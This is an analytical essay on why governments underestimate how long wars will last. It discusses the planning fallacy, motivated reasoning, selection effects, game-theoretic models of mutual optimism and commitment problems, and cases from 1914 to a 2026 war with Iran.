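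Choosing the reference class is the difficult step. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a broad class gives plenty of cases but mixes very different ones, while a narrow class may contain too few. In 2003, a planner who classed Iraq with wars between states would have expected the war to last months, while one who classed it with foreign-backed fights against insurgents would have expected about a decade. Both classes were reasonable at the time. A leader who wants a short war can also choose a class of short wars, such as attacks by strong states on weak ones.

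The method has been tried mainly in construction. In 2004 guidance for Britain's Department for Transport, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues used data from 46 past rail projects to advise planners on budgets. They recommended adding 40% to a rail budget for an even chance of staying within the new total, and 57% for an 80% chance. These figures are based on how far past budgets fell short and don't measure how well corrected budgets perform.

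An early use of forecasting from similar past projects was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, where reviewers raised the estimate from £320 million to about £400 million. The city opened a tram line in 2014 at a cost of £776 million. The route had changed in between, so the comparison is loose, but the correction was in the right direction and much too small. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method more broadly in 2016 on a set of real construction projects and found that it beat the usual methods for forecasting both cost and time. How well it worked depended on how similar the past projects were, which is discouraging for predicting wars because close matches are hard to find.

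Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends the outside view with little reservation in his essay *Planning Fallacy*. For projects broadly like past ones, he advises asking an experienced outsider how long such projects take and accepting the answer, however long it sounds. But outsiders can also guess too high, as observers in the Waterloo study did. Kahneman and Tversky were more cautious, and wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure they proposed.

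They also suggested predicting the overrun instead of the total, so that forecasters can compare projects that seem to have little in common. The costs of a new aircraft and a new drug may not be usefully similar, but both projects have a budget, and a forecaster can ask by what percentage such budgets usually fall short. For wars, this would mean measuring how many times longer than planned past wars lasted, which nobody has yet done.

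## Motivated reasoning and promises of a short war

People commit the planning fallacy even when they gain nothing from a short forecast, but leaders who want a war do gain from one. Their wish for a quick victory can lead them to believe the war will be short, and they may also tell the public so to win support.

### Wishing, overconfidence and understatement

A minister swayed by motivated reasoning wants to believe the war will be quick, so they trust reports that support this and find fault with the others. An overconfident minister may not want the war, but is too sure of most judgements and overrates the army's skill. A minister who practises strategic understatement privately expects a longer war than they announce. All three make similar public statements, but the other evidence they leave should differ.

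| Evidence | Wishful belief | General overconfidence | Strategic understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimate | As short as the public one | As short as the public one | Longer than the public one |
| Forecasts for wars the minister opposes | Longer | Just as confident | Whatever suits the minister's purpose |
| Orders for ammunition and winter clothing | Enough for a short war | Enough for a short war | Enough for a long war, placed quietly |
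| A private bet on the public date | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

Historians judge whether ministers believed their own forecasts by looking for actions that would have been foolish if they didn't. Kitchener's call for three-year volunteers in 1914 fits the long war he predicted in cabinet. A large order for winter clothing is also good evidence that a government expected to be fighting in winter. The lack of such an order is weaker evidence that it expected a short war, because the finance ministry may have refused to pay for one. Private papers also need care, since some people write diaries with historians in mind.

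A leader who knowingly understates how long a war will last can also come to believe the estimate after months of repeating it to the public before the invasion. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), the economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele describe experiments at international debating competitions, where organisers assign each team a side at random. Debaters came to think that the facts favoured the side they had been assigned.

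### A forecast that leaders believed, and one they did not

Germany's leaders seem to have believed their own forecast of a short war when they invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, though the fighting lasted until May 1945. On 3 July Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, wrote in his diary that Germany had probably won the campaign within two weeks. On 14 July Hitler ordered industry to prepare for a smaller army and put its main effort into aircraft, which would have been reckless if he privately expected years of fighting in the east. On 11 August Halder wrote that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

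People can make this mistake without wishful thinking. The day after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Henry Stimson, the American war secretary, told President Roosevelt that his planners expected Germany to win in one to three months. The planners wanted Germany to lose, but they underestimated the Soviet defenders just as the Germans did. In 2022, the Russian attackers and the outsiders who feared their success both underestimated Kyiv's defenders too.

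Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War, privately expected a longer war than his public remarks suggested. After a visit to Vietnam, he wrote in a memorandum to President Johnson on 14 October 1966 that the prospects of a satisfactory end within two years were bad, and recommended "girding, openly, for a longer war". The memorandum became public when the analyst Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. Ellsberg had been on McNamara's flight home, and recalled in his memoir *Secrets* (2002) that McNamara agreed on the plane that things were worse than a year before, then told reporters at the airport that he had seen great progress.

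Ellsberg fiercely opposed the war by the time he told that story, but the memorandum supports its first half. McNamara named no date at the airport, so he was hiding how the war was going more than how long it would last. Even in private he was too hopeful, or at least too vague, since American forces fought until January 1973.

### The case that hawks have an unfair advantage

In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) reviewed the errors of judgement that psychologists had documented and concluded that almost all of them favour hawks, people inclined to suspicion and the use of force. They argued that if a hawk and a dove advise the same leader, the hawk's case will sound more persuasive than it should.

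People tend to overrate their own abilities and their control over events, which would make a leader expect a short war. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better teachers than the average at their institution. In another, people who had started small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, though about one in three such businesses succeeds.

Other errors would make the war itself longer. Most people who have to choose between a certain loss of $900 and a 90% chance of losing $1,000 take the gamble, although the average loss is the same. A government that is losing a war faces a similar choice between settling now and fighting on with a slim chance of avoiding the loss. Each side also feels its own concessions as losses, so they weigh more heavily than equal concessions from the other side. Psychology might therefore lead governments to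 underestimate how long a war will last and also to prolong it.

Kahneman and Renshon's most direct evidence about fighting comes from a wargame study that Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues published in 2006. Johnson's team recruited 200 volunteers around Cambridge, Massachusetts, not all of them students. Each player led an imaginary country in a dispute with another over diamonds on their border. In each of six rounds, players divided their country's wealth among its army, infrastructure and cash reserves, and could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. The researchers paid everyone to take part and promised a bonus for winning.

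Before the game, each player predicted where they would finish among the 200, with 1 as the best rank. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100. Players who later launched unprovoked attacks predicted an average rank of 60, and those who avoided war predicted 75. Both groups were too optimistic, especially the attackers. The players who expected to do best tended to do worst.

The experiment links confidence to attacking, but it cannot show that confidence caused the attacks, because the researchers measured confidence without changing it. Some people may be both boastful and aggressive. The link was statistically significant only among men. The players also predicted their rank, not the length of a war, so the result applies to forecasts of a war's length only if people who expect to win also expect to win soon.

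### Objections to the hawkish-bias argument

Kahneman and Renshon conceded that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision. Nearly all their evidence came from experiments that had nothing to do with conflict. They also noted that the optimism may vary by culture, since Japanese participants in one study showed much less of it than Canadians.

The sharpest criticism is historical. The shorter magazine article that preceded the 2009 chapter claimed that almost every decision-maker in 1914 expected a fairly quick and easy victory. This is an overstatement, since neither Kitchener nor Moltke expected one. *Optimism in War*, in American Heritage, gives examples of generals who were too pessimistic. George McClellan, who commanded the main Union army early in the American Civil War, repeatedly overestimated his enemy and may have prolonged the war through his caution. Ludwig von Benedek,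 who led the Austrians against Prussia in 1866, probably thought himself beaten before he began. British and French generals underrated their chances against Hitler before 1939.

These hand-picked cases show that generals can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, but not that the two errors are equally common. A theory of hawkish bias should perhaps apply only to the people who argue for a war, not to everyone who has to fight one.

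Another objection is that governments decide in groups, and colleagues might correct one another's errors. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested this in three large experiments in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*. They looked at taking risks to avoid a loss, undervaluing an offer because a rival made it, and reading hostile intent into an opponent's actions. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader. These errors mostly keep a war going, and the experiments did not test whether a group would correct an optimistic forecast of a war's length.

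### Crossing the Rubicon

In *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), Johnson and the political scientist Dominic Tierney tried to explain why governments that fear each other in peacetime are often overconfident on the eve of war. They built on a model by the psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer, in which people weigh their options fairly impartially before deciding. Once they have decided, they focus on carrying out the decision, look for evidence that it was right, stop considering alternatives and overestimate how much control they have over events. Johnson and Tierney named the theory after the river that Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, which committed him to civil war.

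Unlike the planning fallacy, the theory predicts that a leader's forecast should become more optimistic around the moment of commitment, even without new information. Robert Knox and James Inkster found such a jump in 1968, when they asked 141 people at a Canadian racetrack to rate their horse's chances on a scale from 1 to 7. The median rating was about 3.5 among people waiting to bet and 4.8 among those who had just placed a bet.

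Germany in 1914 provides mixed evidence for motivated reasoning. On 28 July Kaiser Wilhelm wrote that Serbia's reply to Austria's ultimatum had removed every reason for war. Within weeks he promised his troops that they would be home before the leaves fell. This change fits the theory, but a speech to departing soldiers is poor evidence of what he expected.

Moltke's statements are better evidence because he wrote them for the government, not the troops. In late July he warned the chancellor that the coming war would ruin the civilisation of nearly all Europe for decades. On the evening of 1 August, after Germany had mobilised, the Kaiser heard that Britain might stay out if Germany left France alone, and he wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke refused, insisting that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and by his own account he was close to despair.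 He had stopped considering alternatives, as the theory predicts, but he had not become optimistic.

Johnson and Tierney's later *Bad World* (2018) complicates the theory by arguing that bad news influences judgement more than good news does, so leaders exaggerate threats and remember failures better than successes. A leader who did that when predicting the length of a war would expect a long one. This is compatible with the theory if fear dominates before the decision to go to war and confidence dominates after it. But testing that requires dating the decision, and for many wars, including Iraq in 2003, historians disagree about when the leader made it.

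### What a short promise buys

*The Intertemporal Tradeoff in Mobilizing Support for War* (2018, *International Studies Quarterly*) reports an experiment on how predictions of a war's length affect public opinion. Participants answered surveys more than once as a conflict unfolded, with different predictions from the leader and different outcomes. Early in a war the public knows little and relies on what leaders say, so a prediction of a short conflict raised support. Later, people could compare the prediction with events. Approval was highest when the leader had predicted a short war and the war was short. Leaders lost support when their predictions were wrong and when they changed their message.

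An invented example shows why a leader might accept that later cost.

| Public support | Leader promises a short war | Leader warns of a long war |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 58% | 46% |
| Later, if the war is short | 64% | 56% |
| Later, if the war is long | 30% | 42% |

If short and long wars are equally likely, later support averages 47% after a promise of a short war and 49% after a warning of a long one. The promise lowers later support by two percentage points but raises initial support by twelve. A leader who needs majority support to start the war can get it only by making the promise. If the chance of a short war exceeds 60%, the promise also leads to higher later support, so a leader who wishfully believes the chance is that high would see no disadvantage in making it.

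A leader may also care less about support later in a war than at its start. A successor may have to deal with a long war, and a parliament that could have refused to start the war finds it harder to abandon troops already fighting. The penalty for inconsistency also gives leaders a reason to repeat a short forecast instead of admitting that it was wrong.

Promises of a short war can also become vague. Trager and Vavreck found in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that presidents lose less approval for failing to carry out a vague threat than a specific one. If the same holds for forecasts, Trump risked little in March 2026 when he said he would feel the end of the Iran war in his bones.

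A leader who promises a short war can later lose a lot of public support. President Truman's approval was 22% in February 1952, when the economy was in difficulty and the Korean War was in its second year (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). Broken promises do not explain all of such a fall. In *Time is of the essence*, Sanaei (2019) used a randomised survey to separate a war's length from its costs, and found that length alone reduces support. Sanaei's explanation is that people expect a war that has already lasted a long time to last even longer. The survival curve for past wars suggests that this expectation is correct.

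Forecasting a short war does not always win support at the start. American support for the Iraq war rose to 72% after the invasion in 2003. In the weeks before the attack on Iran in 2026, only 21% of Americans favoured starting it, and the outbreak of war did little to unite them, according to an article in the Miami Herald. Trump made little attempt to persuade the public beforehand, and gave his estimate of four to five weeks on the second day. Reason's *Even Dictatorships Don't Fight Wars This Way* (2026) suggests he might have made so little effort because a war that will be over before people form a view seems to need no public case.

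Reminding Americans in April how long earlier wars had lasted does not seem to have kept Trump's supporters behind the Iran war. The share of them who wanted to continue it even at rising cost to Americans at home fell from 50% in May to 37% in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump is right, polls can't decide Iran war*.

### How bad news gets lost

A leader's forecast also depends on what other people report, and leaders filter those reports partly by choosing whom to listen to. Lyndon Johnson shut Vice-President Hubert Humphrey out of discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed sending more troops.

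In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) studied the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was from biographical details such as their career history. Presidents chose more aggressive policies when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views. The study did not measure optimism, so it helps explain short forecasts only if hawkish advisers also tend to expect quick wins.

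The president's experience may affect how well he can check such advice. In *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), Elizabeth Saunders compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Dick Cheney and Colin Powell held senior posts in both, but George H. W. Bush had long experience in foreign policy and his son had very little. Saunders argues that advisers prepare more carefully for a president who can spot a weak plan. Two wars are too few to settle the point, especially since the son set out to replace Iraq's government and the father only to free Kuwait.

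Bad news can also be left out of reports before they reach any adviser. In 1967 the CIA and the American command in Vietnam disagreed about the size of the enemy force. Some CIA analysts put it at around 500,000, including part-time militias, while the command wanted to keep the total below 300,000. In August General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, cabled Washington that the higher figure would clash with the command's "image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion. The CIA gave way in September. Anyone in Washington who trusted the lower figure had reason to expect a shorter war, even without any wishful thinking of their own. At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet Offensive.

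Small distortions at each level of command can add up to a large one. Suppose officers in the field expect a war to last another twelve months, and each of four levels of command takes a tenth off the estimate before passing it up. The leader will hear 12 × 0.9⁴, or just under eight months, although nobody cut the estimate by more than five or six weeks.

Some leaders may ignore the bad news that reaches them. Harden argues in *Leader Narcissism, Inflated Self-Image Maintenance, and War Duration* that highly narcissistic presidents discount losses at the front, trust in their own toughness and persuasiveness, and hold out for an outcome that looks like a win. The paper found that wars between 1897 and 2008 lasted longer under more narcissistic American presidents. However, it covered only eleven wars, and the result often weakened or disappeared under a less restrictive statistical method.

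Leaders who remember past forecasts can recognize a bad one. In September 1941 Emperor Hirohito asked General Hajime Sugiyama, the Japanese army's chief of staff, how long a war with the United States would take. According to the memoirs of the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, Sugiyama said operations in the south would take about three months. Hirohito reminded him that in 1937, as war minister, he had said the war in China would be over in about a month, but it was still going on four years later. Japan still went to war in December. The campaign in South-East Asia took about five months, and the war lasted until August 1945.

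## Why optimists start wars and why the wars go on

A government can start wars on forecasts that are too short even if nobody in it is wishful, boastful or dishonest. Ordinary errors in estimating a war's length are enough if the government attacks only when the estimate is low.

### Optimism by selection

Suppose a war with a neighbour would last 12 months. A leader's staff estimate its length, and their estimate is equally likely to be 4, 12 or 20 months. The estimates are unbiased because they average 12. The leader will attack only if the estimate is six months or less, so war starts only one time in three, when the estimate is 4 months. Every war this leader starts therefore lasts eight months longer than forecast.

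The estimates that kept the peace averaged 16 months, four more than the true length, and these errors balance those in the estimates that led to war. But historians can't discover them, because those wars never happened. Geoffrey Blainey found that governments commonly went to war expecting to win quickly. Because of this selection effect, governments in general could still be too gloomy as often as they are too hopeful. The gloomy ones back down or negotiate, so they never appear on a list of wars.

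The political scientist Dan Altman called a version of this problem the "strategist's curse" in a 2015 article in *Security Studies*. The name echoes the winner's curse in auctions, where the company that wins the rights to an oilfield is often the one that most overestimated the oil. A government compares many ways of using force, and the plan that looks best is often one whose flaws the planners have missed. Suppose the staff in the example draw up five plans that would each really take 12 months, and each plan independently has a one-in-three chance of being estimated at 4 months. The chance that at least one is estimated at 4 months is then 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. Comparing more plans makes a mistaken war more likely, unless the extra planning also makes each estimate more accurate.

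In practice, some wars would be short. Suppose that possible wars last 4, 12 or 20 months in equal numbers, and that a leader's staff predict the right length 60% of the time and each wrong length 20% of the time. If the leader attacks only when they predict 4 months, the average war will last 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.2 × 20, or 8.8 months. The wars last more than twice as long as predicted on average, even though the forecast is right 60% of the time.

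A leader who understood this would correct an estimate of 4 months to 8.8, which is above the limit of six, and would not attack. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the same correction for the planning fallacy, with a predictability of 0.4. So Altman's explanation requires leaders who take their most attractive estimate at face value, but they don't have to be wishful.

### When both sides are optimistic

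A war also needs an opponent who prefers fighting to giving way. That preference is hard to explain, because two governments that agreed on how a war would turn out could adopt its likely result as a settlement and avoid the losses of fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), argued that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to war.

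Suppose the territory in dispute is worth 1. If one side wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c₁ and c₂, then fighting is worth p − c₁ to that side and 1 − p − c₂ to its opponent. These amounts add up to less than 1, so the two sides can divide the territory in a way that leaves both better off than war. If p is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1, any deal that gives the first side between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory is better for both.

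The room for a deal can disappear when the two sides hold different beliefs. Mutual optimism is a state of belief in which both sides expect to gain more from fighting than any settlement could give both of them. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances of victory that each side gives itself, the condition is

(p₁ − c₁) + (p₂ − c₂) > 1.

Suppose one side thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, the other thinks it has a 0.6 chance, and each expects war losses worth 0.1 of the disputed territory. They then expect fighting to be worth 0.6 and 0.5 of the territory. These add up to 1.1, so no division of the territory would give both sides as much as they expect from war. War is possible, though not certain, since they may keep talking until one of them changes its mind. This can happen even if one side expects to lose, because beliefs of 0.9 and 0.4 would give the same total.

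A forecast that is too short makes governments underestimate the cost of war, which can rule out a settlement that a better forecast would have allowed. If both governments expected a long war and put the cost at 0.2 each, what they expected to get from fighting would add up to only 0.9, and a deal would be possible even though each still thought it would probably win.

Testing whether mutual optimism causes wars is hard, because researchers usually infer the optimism after a war has begun. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub avoided this problem in 2016 by studying secret alliances, which make a state stronger than its opponent can know. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, which summarises their work, they calculated each side's chance of victory from the military strength it could see, including its own secret allies, so the two chances could add up to more than 1. Mutual optimism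 raised the estimated likelihood of conflict from 2.7% to 4.3%. Moving the sum of the two chances from 0.8 to 1.3 raised it only from 2.6% to 3.1%. The conflicts they studied are militarised disputes, many of which involve threats but no war, so this is modest evidence that optimism starts disputes, and it doesn't show how long they last.

Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, made the much bolder claim that some false optimism about relative power came before every major war since 1740 (quoted by the Singapore institute RSIS, 2023). But we can't tell from wars alone whether optimism caused them, because it may have been just as common in crises that ended peacefully.

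### Alice, Bob and the enemy's willingness to fight

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, objected that the explanation fails if both governments think carefully. They used a dice game to show why. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree to play, the player with the higher roll gains 1, the other loses 1, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

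If Alice considers only her own die, she should play with a 4, 5 or 6, and so should Bob. But Alice can work out that Bob will refuse with a 3 or less. If she has rolled a 4, she can at best tie, and she would still pay the fee, so she declines. Bob reasons the same way. Once both play only with a 5 or 6, a 5 cannot win either, so each would play only with a 6. Two sixes tie, so Alice and Bob never play, however good their rolls.

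Fey and Ramsay proved that, under certain assumptions, no war can occur in equilibrium, meaning when each government's strategy is the best reply to the other's. They assumed that war is costly, that it happens only if both governments choose it, that both know when it is about to happen, and that their beliefs differ only because they have seen different evidence. An enemy who is willing to fight has probably seen something encouraging, and a careful leader would take that into account. The result still holds if leaders are careless in some ways, such as ignoring bad news. It can fail if leaders start from different beliefs that no evidence explains, as they might if each grew up hearing legends about their own army.

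The most contested assumption is that a war begins only if both sides agree to fight. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), replied that this lets a government impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. In their own model, a satisfied state offers a share of the territory to a dissatisfied one, which can accept or attack. Suppose the dissatisfied state would win 75% of the time if it is strong and 25% if it is weak, and war costs each side the equivalent of 10% of the territory. A strong state will accept 65% of the territory or more, and a weak one 15% or more.

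Suppose the satisfied state thinks its opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong. If it offers 0.65, either type accepts, and it keeps 0.35. If it offers 0.15, a weak opponent accepts, leaving it 0.85, but a strong opponent goes to war, which is worth 0.15 to the satisfied state. The smaller offer is worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.5 on average, so a rational government makes it and ends up at war half the time. It would make the larger offer only if it thought the chance of facing a strong opponent was above 71%.

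Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this. They argued that once the opponent rejects the offer, the satisfied state knows it faces a strong enemy and would like to make a better offer, and that only the rules of the model prevent it from doing so. Slantchev and Tarar replied that if there are three or more types of opponent, the satisfied state may still hope after a rejection that it faces one of middling strength. They also found that if the satisfied state could always reopen talks and so prevent an attack, it would keep the whole status quo forever and concede nothing. They call this result silly, because a dissatisfied state would sooner or later cut the talks short by attacking.

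In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) dropped the assumption that both sides must agree to fight, and criticised the reply for making only one side uncertain. They found that when either government can start a war alone, mutual optimism is never necessary for war, and even two pessimistic governments can fight.

In one example, each country may have a hidden weakness, and peace gives each side half of the prize. A strong country, meaning one without the weakness, has a 55% chance of winning on average, so if war costs 0.1 of the prize, it should prefer peace. But if every strong country attacks, each one expects an opponent that has not attacked to be weak. It has a 65% chance of beating a weak opponent, so attacking is worth 0.55 of the prize, more than the half it would get from peace. The same game also has a peaceful equilibrium, in which nobody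 attacks because nobody expects an attack.

This dispute is about whether perfectly careful leaders could go to war out of optimism, and real leaders are not perfectly careful. The lesson for forecasters is that an enemy's decision to resist is evidence about how long the war will last, so a forecast made before that decision is out of date. On the second evening of Russia's invasion, President Zelensky filmed himself in central Kyiv to show that he had not fled. Forecasters who had relied on his government collapsing should have lengthened their forecasts that night.

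### What fighting should teach

False optimism alone would produce mostly short wars, because fighting shows which side is stronger. A government that finds it has overestimated its army lowers its demands until the two sides can agree. Alex Weisiger, in *Logics of War* (2013), argued that this happens faster when the fighting is more intense, because a series of large battles reveals more than a few skirmishes. In the Six-Day War of 1967, a few days were enough. In the Russo-Polish War of 1919 to 1921, the Bolsheviks largely suspended the fighting to deal with their enemies at home, and both sides kept their incompatible expectations for much longer.

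So a war that starts from optimism can be long or intense, but should not be both. Weisiger sorted wars between states over the past two centuries by length and intensity, counting a war as long if it lasted more than a year and as intense if deaths accumulated quickly.

| Type of war | Examples | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, low intensity | Falklands, Kosovo | 43% | 2% |
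| Short, high intensity | Russo-Finnish War, Gulf War of 1991 | 29% | 3% |
| Long, low intensity | Vietnam, Franco-Turkish War | 18% | 9% |
| Long, high intensity | World wars, Iran–Iraq War | 10% | 86% |

Almost three quarters of the wars ended within a year, as one would expect if fighting usually corrects beliefs. The 10% in the last row are harder to explain, because the armies kept fighting even as they learned about each other through terrible losses.

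Some governments may learn more slowly than the argument assumes. Friedman's doctoral thesis, *Cumulative Dynamics and Strategic Assessment* (2013), examined why American commanders in Vietnam, Iraq and the wars against Native American peoples had trouble judging their own policies, and why they did not always grow more pessimistic as a war dragged on. Commanders in a war of attrition can justify patience because, if every month of fighting wears the enemy down, a year without victory can look like progress and the enemy's collapse may always seem close. But slow learning is a better explanation for guerrilla wars, where evidence is scarce, than for the Western Front, where the armies tested each other every day.

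### When no promise is good enough

Weisiger himself attributes the longest and deadliest wars to commitment problems, in which one side cannot trust the other to keep a deal. These problems usually arise when the balance of power is shifting. A country that expects to grow weaker fears that its rival will make harsher demands in the future, so it may fight now rather than give way later.

An invented example shows that a war can start without optimism on either side. Two governments agree that one of them, the declining power, would have a 60% chance of winning a war today and a 10% chance in five years. War costs each side a tenth of the value of the disputed territory, and its result is permanent. Fighting today is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5, to the declining power. If it waits, its rival will be able to expect 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, from a war and will leave it no more than 0.2. The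 first five years account for 30% of the value of holding the territory, and all later years for 70%. Even if the rival handed over the whole territory for those five years, peace would be worth at most 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44, to the declining power. That is less than the 0.5 it expects from fighting today, so it attacks.

The rival would gladly promise to leave the other state 60% of the territory for ever, which would be better for both than war. But both governments know that in five years the rival would have no reason to keep that promise. Even a rival that means no harm has trouble reassuring the other side, because a hostile one would say the same things. Weisiger notes that before 2003 Saddam Hussein apparently could not show the United States that he had no weapons of mass destruction without also showing Iran that he was weak.

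A battle does little to solve such a problem. To stop its rival's rise, the declining power has to take land or industry, replace a government or destroy an army, so its aims are large from the start. Germany's leaders feared Russia's growth in 1914. Their victory at Tannenberg that August left Russia's population and potential almost untouched, and it took more than three further years before Russia signed away Poland, Ukraine, Finland and the Baltic lands in the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk. *Optimism in War*, the American Heritage article that criticised Kahneman and Renshon, makes a related point about 1914. They implied that a more accurate reading of each other's intentions would have prevented the war, but if Germany was set on fighting Russia, as the article holds, accuracy would not have helped. (Historians still argue about how determined Germany was.)

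Large aims also push governments towards risky plans, since an ordinary campaign will not achieve them. Germany's plan to defeat France in six weeks and its unrestricted submarine warfare of 1917 were both gambles of this kind. This helps explain why very short forecasts can precede very long wars. A government with a commitment problem picks a plan that will end the war quickly if it works, and announces or assumes that timetable. If the plan fails, the government is left in a war it cannot easily settle.

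### Wars to the death

Weisiger describes another kind of commitment problem, which he calls dispositional. One side becomes convinced that its enemy is aggressive by nature and will break any agreement when convenient. That side then refuses to negotiate and demands unconditional surrender, or at least a change of the enemy's government.

Weisiger thinks the belief that an attacker is a war-lover often comes from a misunderstanding. A declining power attacks out of fear of what another country will do, but that country never intended to do it, so its leaders treat the stated fear as a pretext. His best example is the Paraguayan War of the 1860s, in which Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López, attacked both Brazil and Argentina because he expected them to outgrow and dominate his country. On Weisiger's reading, López was right about Argentina, whose leaders recognised his fear and were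 willing to negotiate, but wrong about Brazil, whose leaders refused to deal with him. The war lasted six years and most likely killed more than half of Paraguay's people.

He argues that the Second World War fits the same pattern. Hitler believed that Germany would decline unless it took most of eastern Europe. The Allies did not share that view, saw only aggression, and insisted on unconditional surrender. In the Crimean War, by contrast, the Russians understood British fears about Constantinople and remained open to talks, even though Britain had large aims.

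His statistical tests measure destructiveness by duration, battle deaths and total spending. Larger shifts in the balance of capabilities before a war were associated with unusually destructive wars, mainly because those wars were hard to settle. The other wars tended to be long or intense, but not both.

The evidence has weak points. A shift in power before a war is only an indirect measure of a leader's fear of a further shift after it. Perhaps only ten wars count as long and intense, and they include the two world wars, for which historians can find documents to support almost any theory. Decline also does not always lead to war, since Britain accepted the loss of its empire and deferred to the United States after 1945. Weisiger does not claim that every preventive war is long. In 2003, for example, American forces conquered Iraq within weeks and could then do their own search for weapons.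 He does show fairly well that commitment problems can keep an intense war going after both sides have learned all they can from the fighting.

In pooled data, the chance that a war will end soon falls the longer it lasts, because the data mix quick wars with slow ones. If he is right, this is partly a mix of quick wars driven by mistaken estimates and slow wars driven by distrust. A forecaster on the first day of a war should then ask what promise would end it and who would believe that promise. In Ukraine, a Russian promise was hard to trust from early on, because many Ukrainians expected Russia to use any truce to rearm.

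### Leaders who cannot afford to lose

Some leaders keep fighting because defeat would be worse for them than for their country. Hein Goemans, a political scientist, argued that this is most likely in partial democracies. A defeated leader of a full democracy loses office but stays free. A dictator who loses power may face exile, prison or death, but can usually stay in power after a lost war. The leader of a partial democracy can easily lose power and then face punishment.

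Suppose a leader expects to go to prison after any defeat, large or small. If the leader settles now, the country will lose one province. If the war continues, the country has a 10% chance of losing nothing and a 90% chance of losing two provinces, an average loss of 1.8. Settling is better for the country, but the leader fights on because a settlement means certain prison and continuing the war lowers the chance of prison to 90%.

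Weisiger doubts that such leaders can explain the worst wars. These leaders have to convince their people that victory is near, which becomes harder as casualties mount. Troops can refuse to fight, as many French soldiers did in 1917 and German sailors did at Kiel in 1918, and rivals can remove the leader. A government can hide a small colonial war for years, but not a large one. Fear of losing power can also end a war early. In 1991 Saddam Hussein accepted humiliating terms partly because he needed his army to put down a revolt at home. Goemans and Weisiger still agree that an estimate of when a country has lost is a poor guide to when its leader will admit it.

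### Changing aims and more parties

The side that was attacked can also expand its aims after the war has begun. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, expecting to profit from the disorder after Iran's revolution. By the summer of 1982 the Iranians had pushed most of the invaders out, and Saddam Hussein offered to stop fighting. Iran's leaders decided to carry the war into Iraq and replace his government. They fought for six more years and stopped in August 1988 without achieving this.

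Each extra party that must agree makes a settlement less likely. If every party has a 70% chance of accepting a deal, and they decide independently, two parties will both accept 49% of the time and five will all accept only 17% of the time. David Cunningham reported in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2006 that civil wars last longer when more groups are strong enough to block a settlement by fighting on alone. Chiba and Johnson found something similar for crises that involve coalitions. The real effect is probably smaller than in this calculation, because parties do not decide independently and a strong ally can pressure the others into a deal.

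### Forecasting a victory and forecasting an end

A government can start a war alone, but it usually can't end one unless the enemy also stops fighting. The exceptions are giving in and conquering the enemy so completely that nobody fights on. Trump overlooked this when he said in March 2026 that the war on Iran would end any time he wanted it to. The two sides were still exchanging strikes in December.

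Military planners can estimate how long it will take to break an army, but they can infer little from that about when somebody with the authority to surrender will do so, or whether anybody will obey. In 1870 the Prussians captured Napoleon III and his army at Sedan about six weeks after France declared war. The French deposed him, formed a republic and fought for almost five more months. In June 1900 the British took Pretoria, the capital of the Transvaal, and their commander, Lord Roberts, went home that winter believing the war against the Boers to be practically over. Boer guerrillas held out until May 1902.

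A forecaster can estimate the chance of early military success separately from the chance that the war ends early. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of breaking the enemy's army within two months. If it succeeds, there is a 50% chance that the enemy stops fighting within another two months. If it fails, there is a 10% chance that the two sides reach a deal during the same four months. The chance that the war ends within four months is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. A minister who promises a battlefield victory within two months could therefore be making a reasonable bet, even though the war has about a two-in-three chance of lasting more than four months.

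### Telling selection from bias

Both the selection effect and psychological bias would make the forecasts of states that start wars too short. To tell the two apart, researchers would need forecasts from other people, or from the same people in other circumstances.

| Forecast | If selection alone is at work | If people generally expect wars to be too short |
|---|---|---|
| By the initiator, before attacking | Too short | Too short |
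| By outsiders with their own evidence | Accurate on average, or a little too long | Too short |
| By a government forced into a war | Much smaller error | Too short |
| By the initiator, some months into the war | Smaller error than before | Still too short |

The outsiders' row comes from the earlier example in which the staff named the right length 60% of the time. The wars the leader started lasted 8.8 months on average. An outsider with the same skill but separate evidence would have forecast an average of 10.7 months for them, because the outsider's errors did not affect which wars took place.

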